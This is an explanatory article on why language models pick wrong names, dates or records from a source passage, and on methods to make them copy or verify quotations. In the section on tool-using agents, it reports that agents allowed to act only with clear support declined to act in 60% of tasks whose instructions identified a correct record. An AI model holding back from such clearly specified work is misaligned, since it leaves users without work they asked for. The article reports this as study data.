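- The lexical signal uses the word in the question. It looks for the group that contains "Tim" and takes the item there.
- The reflexive signal is a pointer directly to the answer, "tea".

The model needs the reflexive signal because a Transformer of this kind reads from left to right, and a token can draw only on what came before it. "Tim" comes before "tea", so the stream at "Tim" can't record what Tim loves. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't find "Tim" by searching for a name that carries "tea". It first has to get a pointer to "Tim" from a later position.

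All three signals normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers had to separate them. They ran the model on a second list, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They then copied the residual stream at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer, into the run on the first list. Each signal then led to a different item in the first list.

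| Signal from the second run | What it carries | Item in the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second group | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | Pie |

A further test checked that the reflexive signal is a pointer. When the answer in the second list was "cod", which was not in the first list, the transplant did not make the model answer "cod". The same transplant one layer later did make it answer "cod", because by then the model had turned the pointer into a word.

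The positional signal weakens as the list grows. With 20 groups, it controlled the answer at the beginning and the end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There it became blurred and often pointed to a neighbouring group. The lexical and reflexive signals stayed sharp. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized the mixture in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

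score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to, and the w terms are their weights. A square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width, σ, is greatest towards the middle of the list. If σ is 0.5, the group next to the centre gets 14% of the centre's positional score. If σ is 2, it gets 88%, so position alone barely distinguishes the two groups.

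The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to those of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, where 1 means identical. A version that used only position, and treated it as exact, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. The researchers found the same mixture of signals in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The other two signals can correct a blurred positional signal, so a wrong answer is more likely when they weaken too. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put more filler text between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical signal lost influence and the positional signal became less precise in the first half of the list. They suggest this may explain why models often overlook facts in the middle of long texts. It might also explain why a wrong item sometimes comes from nearby, as 1964 did in Mitra's example, though Mitra's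 model was a different kind of network and had only four years to choose from.

### When one word has to carry two facts

Binding can also fail in a short sentence if its grammar places two facts at the same word. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) first studied what a model stores at each word of a text such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They trained a probe, a simple program for reading information from a model's internal numbers. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the numbers at the words about Bob encoded both his trait and Alice's, in two largely separate forms that the researchers call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

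The model used these slots for different purposes. It used the prior-entity slot in the words about Bob to identify who came after Alice, but not to name the tall character. In the second task, the model gave a different name when the researchers changed the information stored at Alice's words, but changing the copy at Bob's words had no effect.

This suggests a problem with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" has to encode two facts, that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it. Bogdan and Lindsey had models complete statements such as "Bob is the one who prepares", where the right answer is "drinks". They used 100 pairs of sentences with four statements each.

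| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Barely above chance |
| Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Llama 3.3 70B | Regularly wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | Right most consistently |

Random guessing would score 50%, since there are only two objects, and even 75% is not evidence of success. A model that stored just one fact at each object would score 75% on average, because it would answer two of the four statements correctly and guess the other two, getting half of those right.

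Two control versions support the explanation that the shared word causes the difficulty. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store one fact at each name. The two strongest models succeeded, so the limitation is not inherent in language models. Bogdan and Lindsey report only those two models' answers, so it is unclear whether the models store both facts at one word or avoid the need to.

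### Wrong answers when the right link is present

A model can select the wrong item because it never formed the right link, or because it formed the link but did not use it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tried to measure how often a model has the link but answers wrongly. They gave 16 open models, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, a list of eight pairs, each linking a noun to an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The pairs changed on every trial, so the models could not answer from memory.

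For each model, they trained a probe to read the correct action word from the residual stream at the end of the question, then tested it on new trials that the model had answered wrongly. On average, the probe was right about 32% of the time, 19.6 points above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight words on the list. The average covers 14 models, because the other two made too few mistakes to measure. Qwen2.5-14B, the most accurate model, answered 97.9% of the questions correctly.

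The probe might have succeeded by detecting which words were on the list, or which came last. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and changed only the noun in the question. The probe's answer tended to change to the word paired with the new noun, so it was reading a link between the noun and its paired word. But it still failed on about two thirds of the model's wrong answers. In those cases the model may have had no usable link, or the link may have been in a form that a simple probe can't read.

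A readable link is not necessarily one that the model can use, so the researchers also tried to correct the answers by changing the model's internal state. They call this steering. When the probe and the model disagreed, they changed the stream h at the end of the question to

h + 0.5 × ‖h‖ × u

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, and u is a direction of length 1 that points from the average state for the model's answer to the average state for the probe's answer. The method does not need to know the correct answer. In a separate test with six pairs and eight models, it raised accuracy by 16.8 points on average. Changes of the same size in a random direction repaired far fewer errors, 2% to 18% depending on the model.

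Steering also made between 3% and 36% of the correct answers wrong, because the probe was sometimes wrong when the model was right. When the researchers repeated the experiment on eight more models with fixed settings, steering repaired at most 19% of the errors in four of them. There is fairly good evidence that some selection errors happen because the model fails to use a link it has. It is unknown how common these errors are in real passages, since all the tests used artificial lists and one-word answers, and the best model hardly ever failed.

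### Acting on the wrong person or file

Many current systems do more than answer questions. An agent, a language model that can use software tools, may read a list of contacts and then send an email. If it takes the wrong contact from the list, the email goes to the wrong person.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested this with 60 simulated office tasks and five models, including versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova. They use "binding" slightly differently, to mean the match between a phrase such as "the launch document" and a particular record. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but with four methods that required them to act, they chose the wrong record in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs. When agents acted directly, the errors occurred in a few types of task.

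| Why the task was difficult | Wrong record chosen |
|---|---|
| The right record depended on a date or time | 100% |
| The instruction did not identify a single record | 100% |
| Several people or objects shared a name | 20% |
| The same name appeared in several systems | 20% |
| Several document versions, similar accounts or near-duplicates | 0% |

The overall error rate is partly due to the test's design. In some tasks, the instruction fit two files equally well, so neither choice was correct, but the agents had to choose one. The published percentages imply that these tasks made up 25 of the 300 direct runs and 25 of the 78 errors. Without them, the error rate falls from 26% to about 19%. Most of the remaining errors came from time-dependent tasks, where agents typically rescheduled a plausible but wrong meeting about the launch. This resembles the original problem of several dates in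 one passage.

When agents could ask for clarification and were allowed to act only if one record was clearly better supported than the others, they took no wrong actions but completed only 31.7% of the tasks, compared with 74.0% when they acted directly. They were right to ask for clarification in another 8.3%. In the remaining 60%, they did not act, even though the instructions identified a correct record. Some of these tasks were of types in which acting directly had produced no errors.

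### When memory overrides the passage

In the pope example, ChatGPT cited a source that named Leo XIV but answered Francis. It had probably seen that answer many times in training, because Francis had been pope for 12 years and Leo for only a few weeks. This suggests that ChatGPT answered from memory rather than from the source, but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how it handled the source.

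*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of whether a model's answer comes from the passage or from its training. The researchers took questions with a name, date or number as the answer and replaced that answer everywhere in the passage with another of the same type. One passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, and the altered version replaced Germany with Taiwan. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model answered Germany, although the altered passage supported Taiwan. The model's answer must have come from training, because the passage no longer gave it.

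The researchers considered only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They then computed a memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of altered passages for which the model gave the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gave the substitute. If a model gives the original answer for 20% of passages, the substitute for 50% and something else for 30%, M is 20/70, or 29%.

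They fine-tuned the pretrained model T5 on Natural Questions, with one retrieved passage per question, and then tested it. Liu and colleagues later used T5 with a pointer.

| Questions | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|
| Used in training | 29.5% |
| New, but with an answer that appeared in training | 27.1% |
| New, with an answer that did not appear in training | 1.5% |
| From NewsQA, a separate collection about news articles | 9.3% |

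Memory errors were common when the model had learned the answer during this training and rare when it had not. The ratio leaves out answers that were neither the original nor the substitute, and these were frequent. In a sample of 40, almost half appeared nowhere in the passage. Others were selection errors. For example, after the researchers replaced the number of US farmers with "1000 sq metres", the model answered 757,900, the passage's figure for agricultural workers. The altered passages may have caused some of the failures, since people identified the expected answer in only 82% of them, compared with 91% of the originals.

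Larger models relied on memory more. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the 60-million-parameter T5 to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter version. The trend can't be assumed to hold for current models, which are much larger still, because they go through other kinds of training and the T5 models had all learned from a single set of questions.

T5 also relied more on memory when Longpre and colleagues trained it with less relevant passages, probably because the model learns to ignore passages if they often lack the answer. Training with passages that always contained the answer made the memorization ratio very small. Adding altered passages to the training data also lowered it, from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers.

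When the researchers replaced a date or number with a name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. It was more likely to follow the passage when they replaced one kind of name with another, such as Saint Peter with the United Nations. Relying on memory can protect a model from absurd replacements like these, so a memory error in this test is not always a fault for the user. But it also makes the model miss real changes, such as a new pope.

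An extractive model almost never gave the original answer. It had answered all the questions correctly before they were altered, but afterwards it answered at least 15% of them, and 27% on NewsQA, with something other than the substitute. Restricting a model to the words of the passage therefore removed almost all the memory errors but not the selection errors.

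## Making current models quote the source

Current language models can copy from a passage without a pointer mechanism, but nothing forces them to. Developers have tried to restore copying by training models to prefer copied answers, changing how a model picks each word, having software insert the quotations, and checking answers against the source afterwards. All four methods can reduce the number of words that come from outside the passage, but they are much less effective when the model copies the wrong words from it.

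### Training a model to prefer copied answers

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained small open models to answer mostly in the passage's own words, and called the result CopyPasteLLM. To measure copying, they divide an answer into fragments, each the longest run of words that also occurs in the passage:

copy coverage = (f₁ + f₂ + …) / n

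copy density = (f₁² + f₂² + …) / n

Here n is the number of words in the answer, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the fragment lengths. Coverage is the share of the answer that also appears in the passage. Density rises with fragment length, and an answer copied in one piece has a density equal to its length.

Suppose the passage reads "The United Kingdom carried out its last executions in 1964 and abolished the death penalty in 1998", and the question is when the country abolished the death penalty.

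| Answer | Fragment lengths | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United Kingdom abolished the death penalty in 1998. | 3, 6 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| The United Kingdom abolished the death penalty in 1964. | 3, 5, 1 | 1.00 | 3.9 |
| The United Kingdom abolished the death penalty in 1997. | 3, 5 | 0.89 | 3.8 |
| Britain ended capital punishment in 1998. | 2 | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| The United Kingdom carried out its last executions in 1964. | 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

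Coverage drops for 1997, a vocabulary error, but not for 1964, a selection error. The correct paraphrase has the lowest scores, and a sentence that does not answer the question has the highest density.

Long and colleagues wrote three prompts that make an existing model copy more:

- **CP-Order:** the model picks relevant sentences from the passage and puts them in order, without adding anything.
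- **CP-Link:** the model may also write short transitions between the sentences, of up to 15 words each.
- **CP-Refine:** the model writes an answer, and a second prompt has it review the answer for copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency. It then revises the answer, for up to five rounds, until a copying score reaches 0.99.

The copying score in CP-Refine is

0.6 × coverage + the smaller of (density^0.25 / 4) and 0.4

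The correct first answer in the table would score 0.97 and go back for revision, while the sentence about the last executions would score 1.00 and pass. The reviewer may flag a sentence as irrelevant, but only the copying score determines when revision stops.

With Llama 3.1 8B, CP-Order averaged 91.4 for faithfulness and CP-Refine averaged 88.7, compared with 77.4 for a prompt that asked for citations. These scores come from programs that compare an answer with its passage, so a copied sentence scores well even if it answers a different question.

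The copied answers then served as training material:

1. For each of 365 questions, a large model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote six answers, three with the copying prompts and three with ordinary ones.
2. A program discarded answers that did poorly on faithfulness, copying, relevance or fluency.
3. Another language model compared the remaining answers in pairs, looking for altered facts and false connections, and the answer with the best record became the preferred one.
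4. If the correct conclusion was known, the program added it to the end of the preferred answer and added wrong conclusions to the other copied answers. Long and colleagues call this answer stamping.
5. Training made the preferred answer more probable relative to each rejected one.

The last step uses a standard method called direct preference optimization. For each pair of answers, the penalty is

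loss = −log σ(0.3 × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

P is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The loss starts at about 0.69, when the two models are identical, and falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Each question supplied about five pairs. Because of the stamping, a rejected answer can copy the passage as closely as the preferred one does and differ mainly in its conclusion, so the training also teaches the model to draw the right conclusion from the passage.

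Long and colleagues tested the result on FaithEval and ConFiQA, two collections whose passages contain deliberately false statements. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with the passage. These are the accuracy figures for versions of Llama 3 8B.

| Test | CopyPasteLLM | Context-DPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval | 92.8% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| ConFiQA, one step of reasoning | 83.6% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
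| ConFiQA, several steps, one false | 80.9% | 88.4% | 75.5% |
| ConFiQA, several steps, all false | 86.8% | 92.1% | 81.4% |

Context-DPO, the strongest rival, had trained on 18,000 examples from ConFiQA, which helps explain its lead there. CopyPasteLLM led on FaithEval, but it had a similar advantage, since 241 of its 365 training questions came from that collection. Long and colleagues removed those questions from the test, but the remaining 759 are of the same kind. CopyPasteLLM's lead of 5 to 9 points on ConFiQA over the methods other than Context-DPO is better evidence in its favor, because it had not trained on ConFiQA.

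Accuracy here means choosing the right lettered option. Long and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning and checked whether the expected answer appeared in it. On FaithEval, it appeared in 37.2% of cases for CopyPasteLLM and 36.7% for Context-DPO, which cut CopyPasteLLM's lead from 12.6 points to 0.5. This measure is rough because the expected answers are long and hard to match exactly, but it is closer than multiple choice to the task of writing a correct name or date.

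Copying and answer stamping both contributed to the training's success. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on ConFiQA fell drastically without answer stamping, often almost to the level of the untrained model. Accuracy was also lower when Long and colleagues trained the model on ordinary answers instead of copied ones.

### Does more copying mean fewer errors?

The idea for CopyPasteLLM came from a correlation. Annotators had marked every unsupported word in six models' answers to 839 questions, and Long and colleagues found that the models that copied more had fewer unsupported words. However, the comparison is between models, so it has only six data points. The models also differ in size and training, and a better model might both copy more and make fewer mistakes. Part of the correlation is probably automatic, because annotators have little reason to mark a phrase as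 unsupported if it appears word for word in the passage.

A related weakness of the tests is that when a passage is deliberately false, a model scores higher by repeating it than by giving the true answer. On FaithEval, GPT-4o scored 47.5% and the much smaller Mistral 7B scored 73.8%, but this doesn't show that Mistral is the more reliable source of facts. A model should follow the passage when asked what a contract says, but not when asked about a drug dose that the page misprints.

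CopyPasteLLM also improved accuracy when the passages were true, from an average of 90.3% to 95.7% across three base models. The gain depended on how clear the evidence was. On medical questions where experts had agreed about the answer from the start, Llama 3 8B scored 75.5% when prompted to rely on the passage and 86.9% after training. Where the experts had first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell slightly. Long and colleagues explain that an ambiguous passage may have no fragment that settles the question, so there is nothing useful to copy.

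### Comparing predictions with and without the passage

Other methods leave the model as it is and change how a program picks each word from its predictions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which is aimed at memory errors. The program runs the model twice at every step, once with the passage and once without it, and combines the two scores for each word:

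adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with passage − α × score without passage

It then applies softmax as usual. With α at 0, this is ordinary decoding. Higher values of α favour words that the passage makes more likely. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the passage contradicts the model's memory.

In their example, the passage states that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina has won, the language model LLaMA answered "Two", which was true until 2022. The table uses invented scores to show how the method corrects this error and how it affects a choice between two years in the same passage.

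| Word | Score with passage | Score without passage | Adjusted score (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Three | 4.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 1964 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 1998 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 9.0 |

"Three" overtakes "Two" because only the passage supports it. But the passage raises the scores of both years, and if the model's memory favours neither, the method doubles the gap between their scores. A model that gave 1964 a probability of 62% would now give it 73%. Context-aware decoding can therefore make selection errors more likely while it corrects memory errors.

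Shi and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions and on NQ-Swap, which uses Longpre and colleagues' method to replace the answer in each passage with another name. The figures are percentages of exact matches.

| Model | NQ-Swap, ordinary | NQ-Swap, context-aware | Natural Questions, ordinary | Natural Questions, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

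LLaMA, which had no special training in following instructions, improved greatly. FLAN-T5 had such training and already followed most of the altered passages. It gained 4 points on those and lost 3 on the ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to Natural Questions being in FLAN-T5's training data. Current assistants also have extensive training in following instructions, so their gains would probably be closer to FLAN-T5's than to LLaMA's.

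### A pointer added during decoding

Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, came closer to the original pointer. Their method mixes copying and generation much as the pointer-generator did, but it needs no training. They designed it for legal texts, in which exact wording matters. It works as follows:

1. While the model reads the passage, a program stores its internal state at every token, together with the token that comes next. The state after "abolished the death penalty in" is stored with "1998".
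2. At each step of the answer, the program measures the distance between the model's current state and the stored ones. A stored state at distance d gets a similarity of exp(−d).
3. The program takes the most similar states, adds up the similarities for each next token, and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. The result is the copy distribution.

If the answer so far is "The United Kingdom abolished the death penalty in", the current state should resemble the state stored just before "1998" in the passage more than the one stored just before "1964", where the preceding words are "last executions in". The copy distribution may therefore help the model select the right date, at least if the answer is worded like the passage.

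The final probability of a word is

P(w) = λ × P_model(w) + (1 − λ) × P_copy(w)

with

λ = exp(−H / log V)

λ has the same role as p_gen in the pointer-generator. H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how uncertain it is, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The program also smooths λ over recent steps. Without smoothing, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives the following weights.

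| The model's prediction | λ | Weight on copying |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on one year, 1% on another | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| Evenly split between two years | 0.935 | 6.5% |
| Evenly split among ten tokens | 0.80 | 20% |
| Evenly split over the whole vocabulary | 0.37 | 63% |

By this formula, copying can decide between two years that are about equally likely, but it can hardly change the answer of a confident model. If a model assigns a high probability to a former pope's name because the name appeared many times in training, the pointer has almost no effect.

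Santosh and colleagues compared the methods on five legal collections. A program scored how faithful each answer was to its passages. The scores for Mistral 7B are below.

| Collection | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | CoCoLex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about contracts | 76.3 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| Australian law | 59.9 | 59.0 | 60.9 |
| Financial regulations | 90.8 | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| European Court of Human Rights | 89.7 | 89.3 | 92.3 |
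| US federal cases | 74.0 | 66.4 | 79.5 |

Context-aware decoding helped only with the contracts, where the answers are short. On the US cases, which require long passages of legal analysis, it lowered faithfulness by nearly 8 points. CoCoLex was best on all five datasets. Just one legal expert rated answers to 25 of the human rights questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave CoCoLex only a slightly higher score for faithfulness than ordinary decoding, 4.44 compared with 4.24.

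Context-aware decoding took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, and CoCoLex took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long. Both methods also need access to the model's internal numbers or full predictions, so they suit open models better than commercial ones that return only text.

Long and colleagues later compared CoCoLex with their own model, CopyPasteLLM, and got worse results. With Llama 3 8B, CoCoLex's answers had a median coverage of 0.99 and a median density of 50, although the median answer was 75 tokens long. Most of the answers must therefore have consisted of long blocks of the passage. CopyPasteLLM had a coverage of 0.84 and a density of 10.5. On the simplest ConFiQA questions, the expected answer appeared in 37.4% of CoCoLex's responses, compared with 91.4% when a prompt simply told the same model to rely on the passage. Long and colleagues call this "blind copying". The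 low score may partly reflect the kind of test, since reproducing a clause often answers a legal question well but doesn't suit a question that needs a single name.

### Letting software insert the exact text

A model can give the location of a passage in the source so that ordinary software inserts the words and the model doesn't have to copy them itself. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern for quotations, under the name Deterministic Quoting.

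*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method for generating text from data tables. To report on a basketball game, the model writes normal sentences but puts the name of a data field wherever a value belongs, such as "visitor.city" in place of "Portland". A program then replaces each field name with its value. The model can also write a small calculation, such as the sum of two fields, which the program carries out. This would suit a question about how many years passed between the last executions and abolition, where the passage gives both dates but not the answer, 34.

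The inserted value always matches the table, but the model may still name the wrong field. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the references in reports on 20 games and found that 99.8% were correct with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4, both of which are now old models. Choosing the right field in a table is easier than finding the right number in a passage, because every number in the table is already labelled with its player and statistic.

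With SymGen, the program prints "undefined" when the model names a field that does not exist, which happened in up to 4% of outputs, depending on the model and the prompt. The model can also write a number directly, without a reference. In another test, GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries of famous scientists from data with deliberately altered facts, so the model could make errors by relying on its memory. A program then recovered 71.8% of the facts from the text with SymGen and 69.1% without it, but when the prompt included two examples, SymGen was slightly behind (78.6% against 79.3%).

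Companies now offer a similar feature for ordinary documents. Anthropic's *Citations* describes how it works with the company's Claude models:

1. Software divides each document into sentences.
2. The model writes its answer and marks which sentences support each part, in an internal format.
3. Software turns these marks into the exact text of the sentences and their location in the document.

According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations*, the citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. A quotation therefore cannot contain a changed word or an invented sentence. The guarantee does not cover the answer, which the model still writes itself. It could write that abolition came in 1964 and cite a sentence that contains both 1964 and 1998. The quotation would be genuine, and a reader who checked it only for 1964 would find that year. Developers can divide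 a document into smaller pieces, one for each date, which would make such a mismatch easier to see. Anthropic also warns that when a developer asks for a list of values, the system does not guarantee a citation for each one.

### Exact quotations of the wrong passage

The best current models need almost no help from software to quote a source accurately. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The table uses the paper's strictest rule for linking a quotation to a claim.

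| Model | Claims with a quotation | Claims with a quotation that passed the word-for-word check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.7% | 34.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% |

More than a quarter of GPT-4.1 mini's quotations failed the check, but almost none of those from the last three models did. Having software insert the quoted text can still remove the last few errors, and it means the model doesn't have to generate the quotation. The check does not test whether a quotation supports the claim, so these figures don't measure how well the models choose what to quote.

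Choosing the right text is much harder. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about research papers using only exact excerpts. They call it hallucination-free because it cannot write words that aren't in the papers. To test how well models choose excerpts, they took 20 questions with five retrieved passages each and marked the relevant text by hand. They then scored the models' choices against the marked text using F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen words that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant words that were chosen).

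| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, prompted to choose more text | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |

Even the best model was far from agreeing with the researchers. Some of the gap is a matter of judgment, because Recski and colleagues found it difficult to decide what was relevant, and the test had only 20 questions. But 53 of the 100 passages contained nothing relevant, and the version of Mistral in the table returned nothing for only 35. One question asked how many training examples were left after downsampling (cutting down the data) in research on hate speech. A retrieved passage gave many statistics about a hate speech dataset but did not mention downsampling. Four of the systems still returned excerpts from it, including tables of dataset sizes. A user could easily mistake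 one of those numbers for the answer, a selection error that exact quotation does not prevent.

A model can also attach a citation to a statement that came from somewhere else. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model added a citation was separate from where it got the statement. A model could therefore answer from memory and then cite a passage on the same subject.

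### Checking the answer afterwards

In the simplest check, a program lists every name, number and date in the answer and looks for each one in the source. This requires no access to the model. The table shows this check applied to the passage about the death penalty, alongside a stricter check that turns each number back into a question.

| Answer | Correct? | Is the number in the passage? | Does the passage give this number for this question? |
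|---|---|---|---|
| Abolished in 1998 | Yes | Yes, passes | Yes, passes |
| Abolished in 1997 | No, vocabulary error | No, flagged | No, flagged |
| Abolished in 1964 | No, selection error | Yes, passes | No, flagged |
| 34 years from the last executions to abolition | Yes | No, flagged | Yes, after a subtraction |

Matching catches the vocabulary error but not the selection error. It catches a memory error only when the wrong answer doesn't appear in the passage. If an article about Pope Leo XIV never mentions Francis, matching would catch "Francis" as the name of the current pope. But most articles about a new pope name the previous one, so matching would usually miss this error.

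A value in an answer can match the wrong entry in the source. For comparison with SymGen, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had a program search each basketball report for values from the table and link every match to its field. Only 35% of these links were right for reports by GPT-3.5 and 46% for those by GPT-4. A box score has many small numbers, so a 7 in the report might be one player's rebounds or another's assists. Years and surnames repeat less often, so matching should work better for them.

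More advanced detectors can have the same blind spot. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) presents a method for finding invented names, dates and citations as a model writes, but notes that many factual errors state a false relationship between real entities and so contain no single invented entity to detect.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposed a check for official statistics that ties each number to a record. The record gives the number's value, what it measures, and the country and year it covers. The model has to attach a record's identifier to every number it writes, and software compares the number with the record's value before the answer appears on screen. If they agree, the software marks the number as verified. A number without an identifier appears unmarked.

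The software checks the number against the record but not the sentence around it. If the model writes about economic growth in 2024 and attaches the record for 2023, the number from 2023 passes. A reader can find the mistake by opening the details behind the mark. The rounding rule can also be too loose. In Solatorio's example, growth in the Philippines is 5.7%, which a model may report as 6% if the settings allow whole numbers. But the rule rounds both values before comparing them, so 6.4% would also pass.

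To catch selection errors, a check has to test the link between the number and what it describes. *MARCH* (2026) includes such a test. For every important number in an answer, a language model writes a question specific enough that only that number is a correct reply. If the answer states that 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025, the question has to mention Beijing. For the wrong answer above, the question would be "When did the United Kingdom abolish the death penalty?" A checker that answers it from the passage should get 1998, which does not match the 1964 in the answer.

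Checking only works if the checker reads more carefully than the model that wrote the answer. If a sentence contains two years and the checker also picks 1964, the error appears confirmed. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that check legal citations. They tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic, even when it came from the wrong part of the case and did not support the claim. A new prompt told them to test whether the specific page supported the claim, and gave an example of a related but wrong page. On the hard cases, recall rose by 10 to 28 percentage points in one collection and by 7 to 36 points in another. The original prompt was therefore part of the problem, and the models could read more precisely than they had at first.
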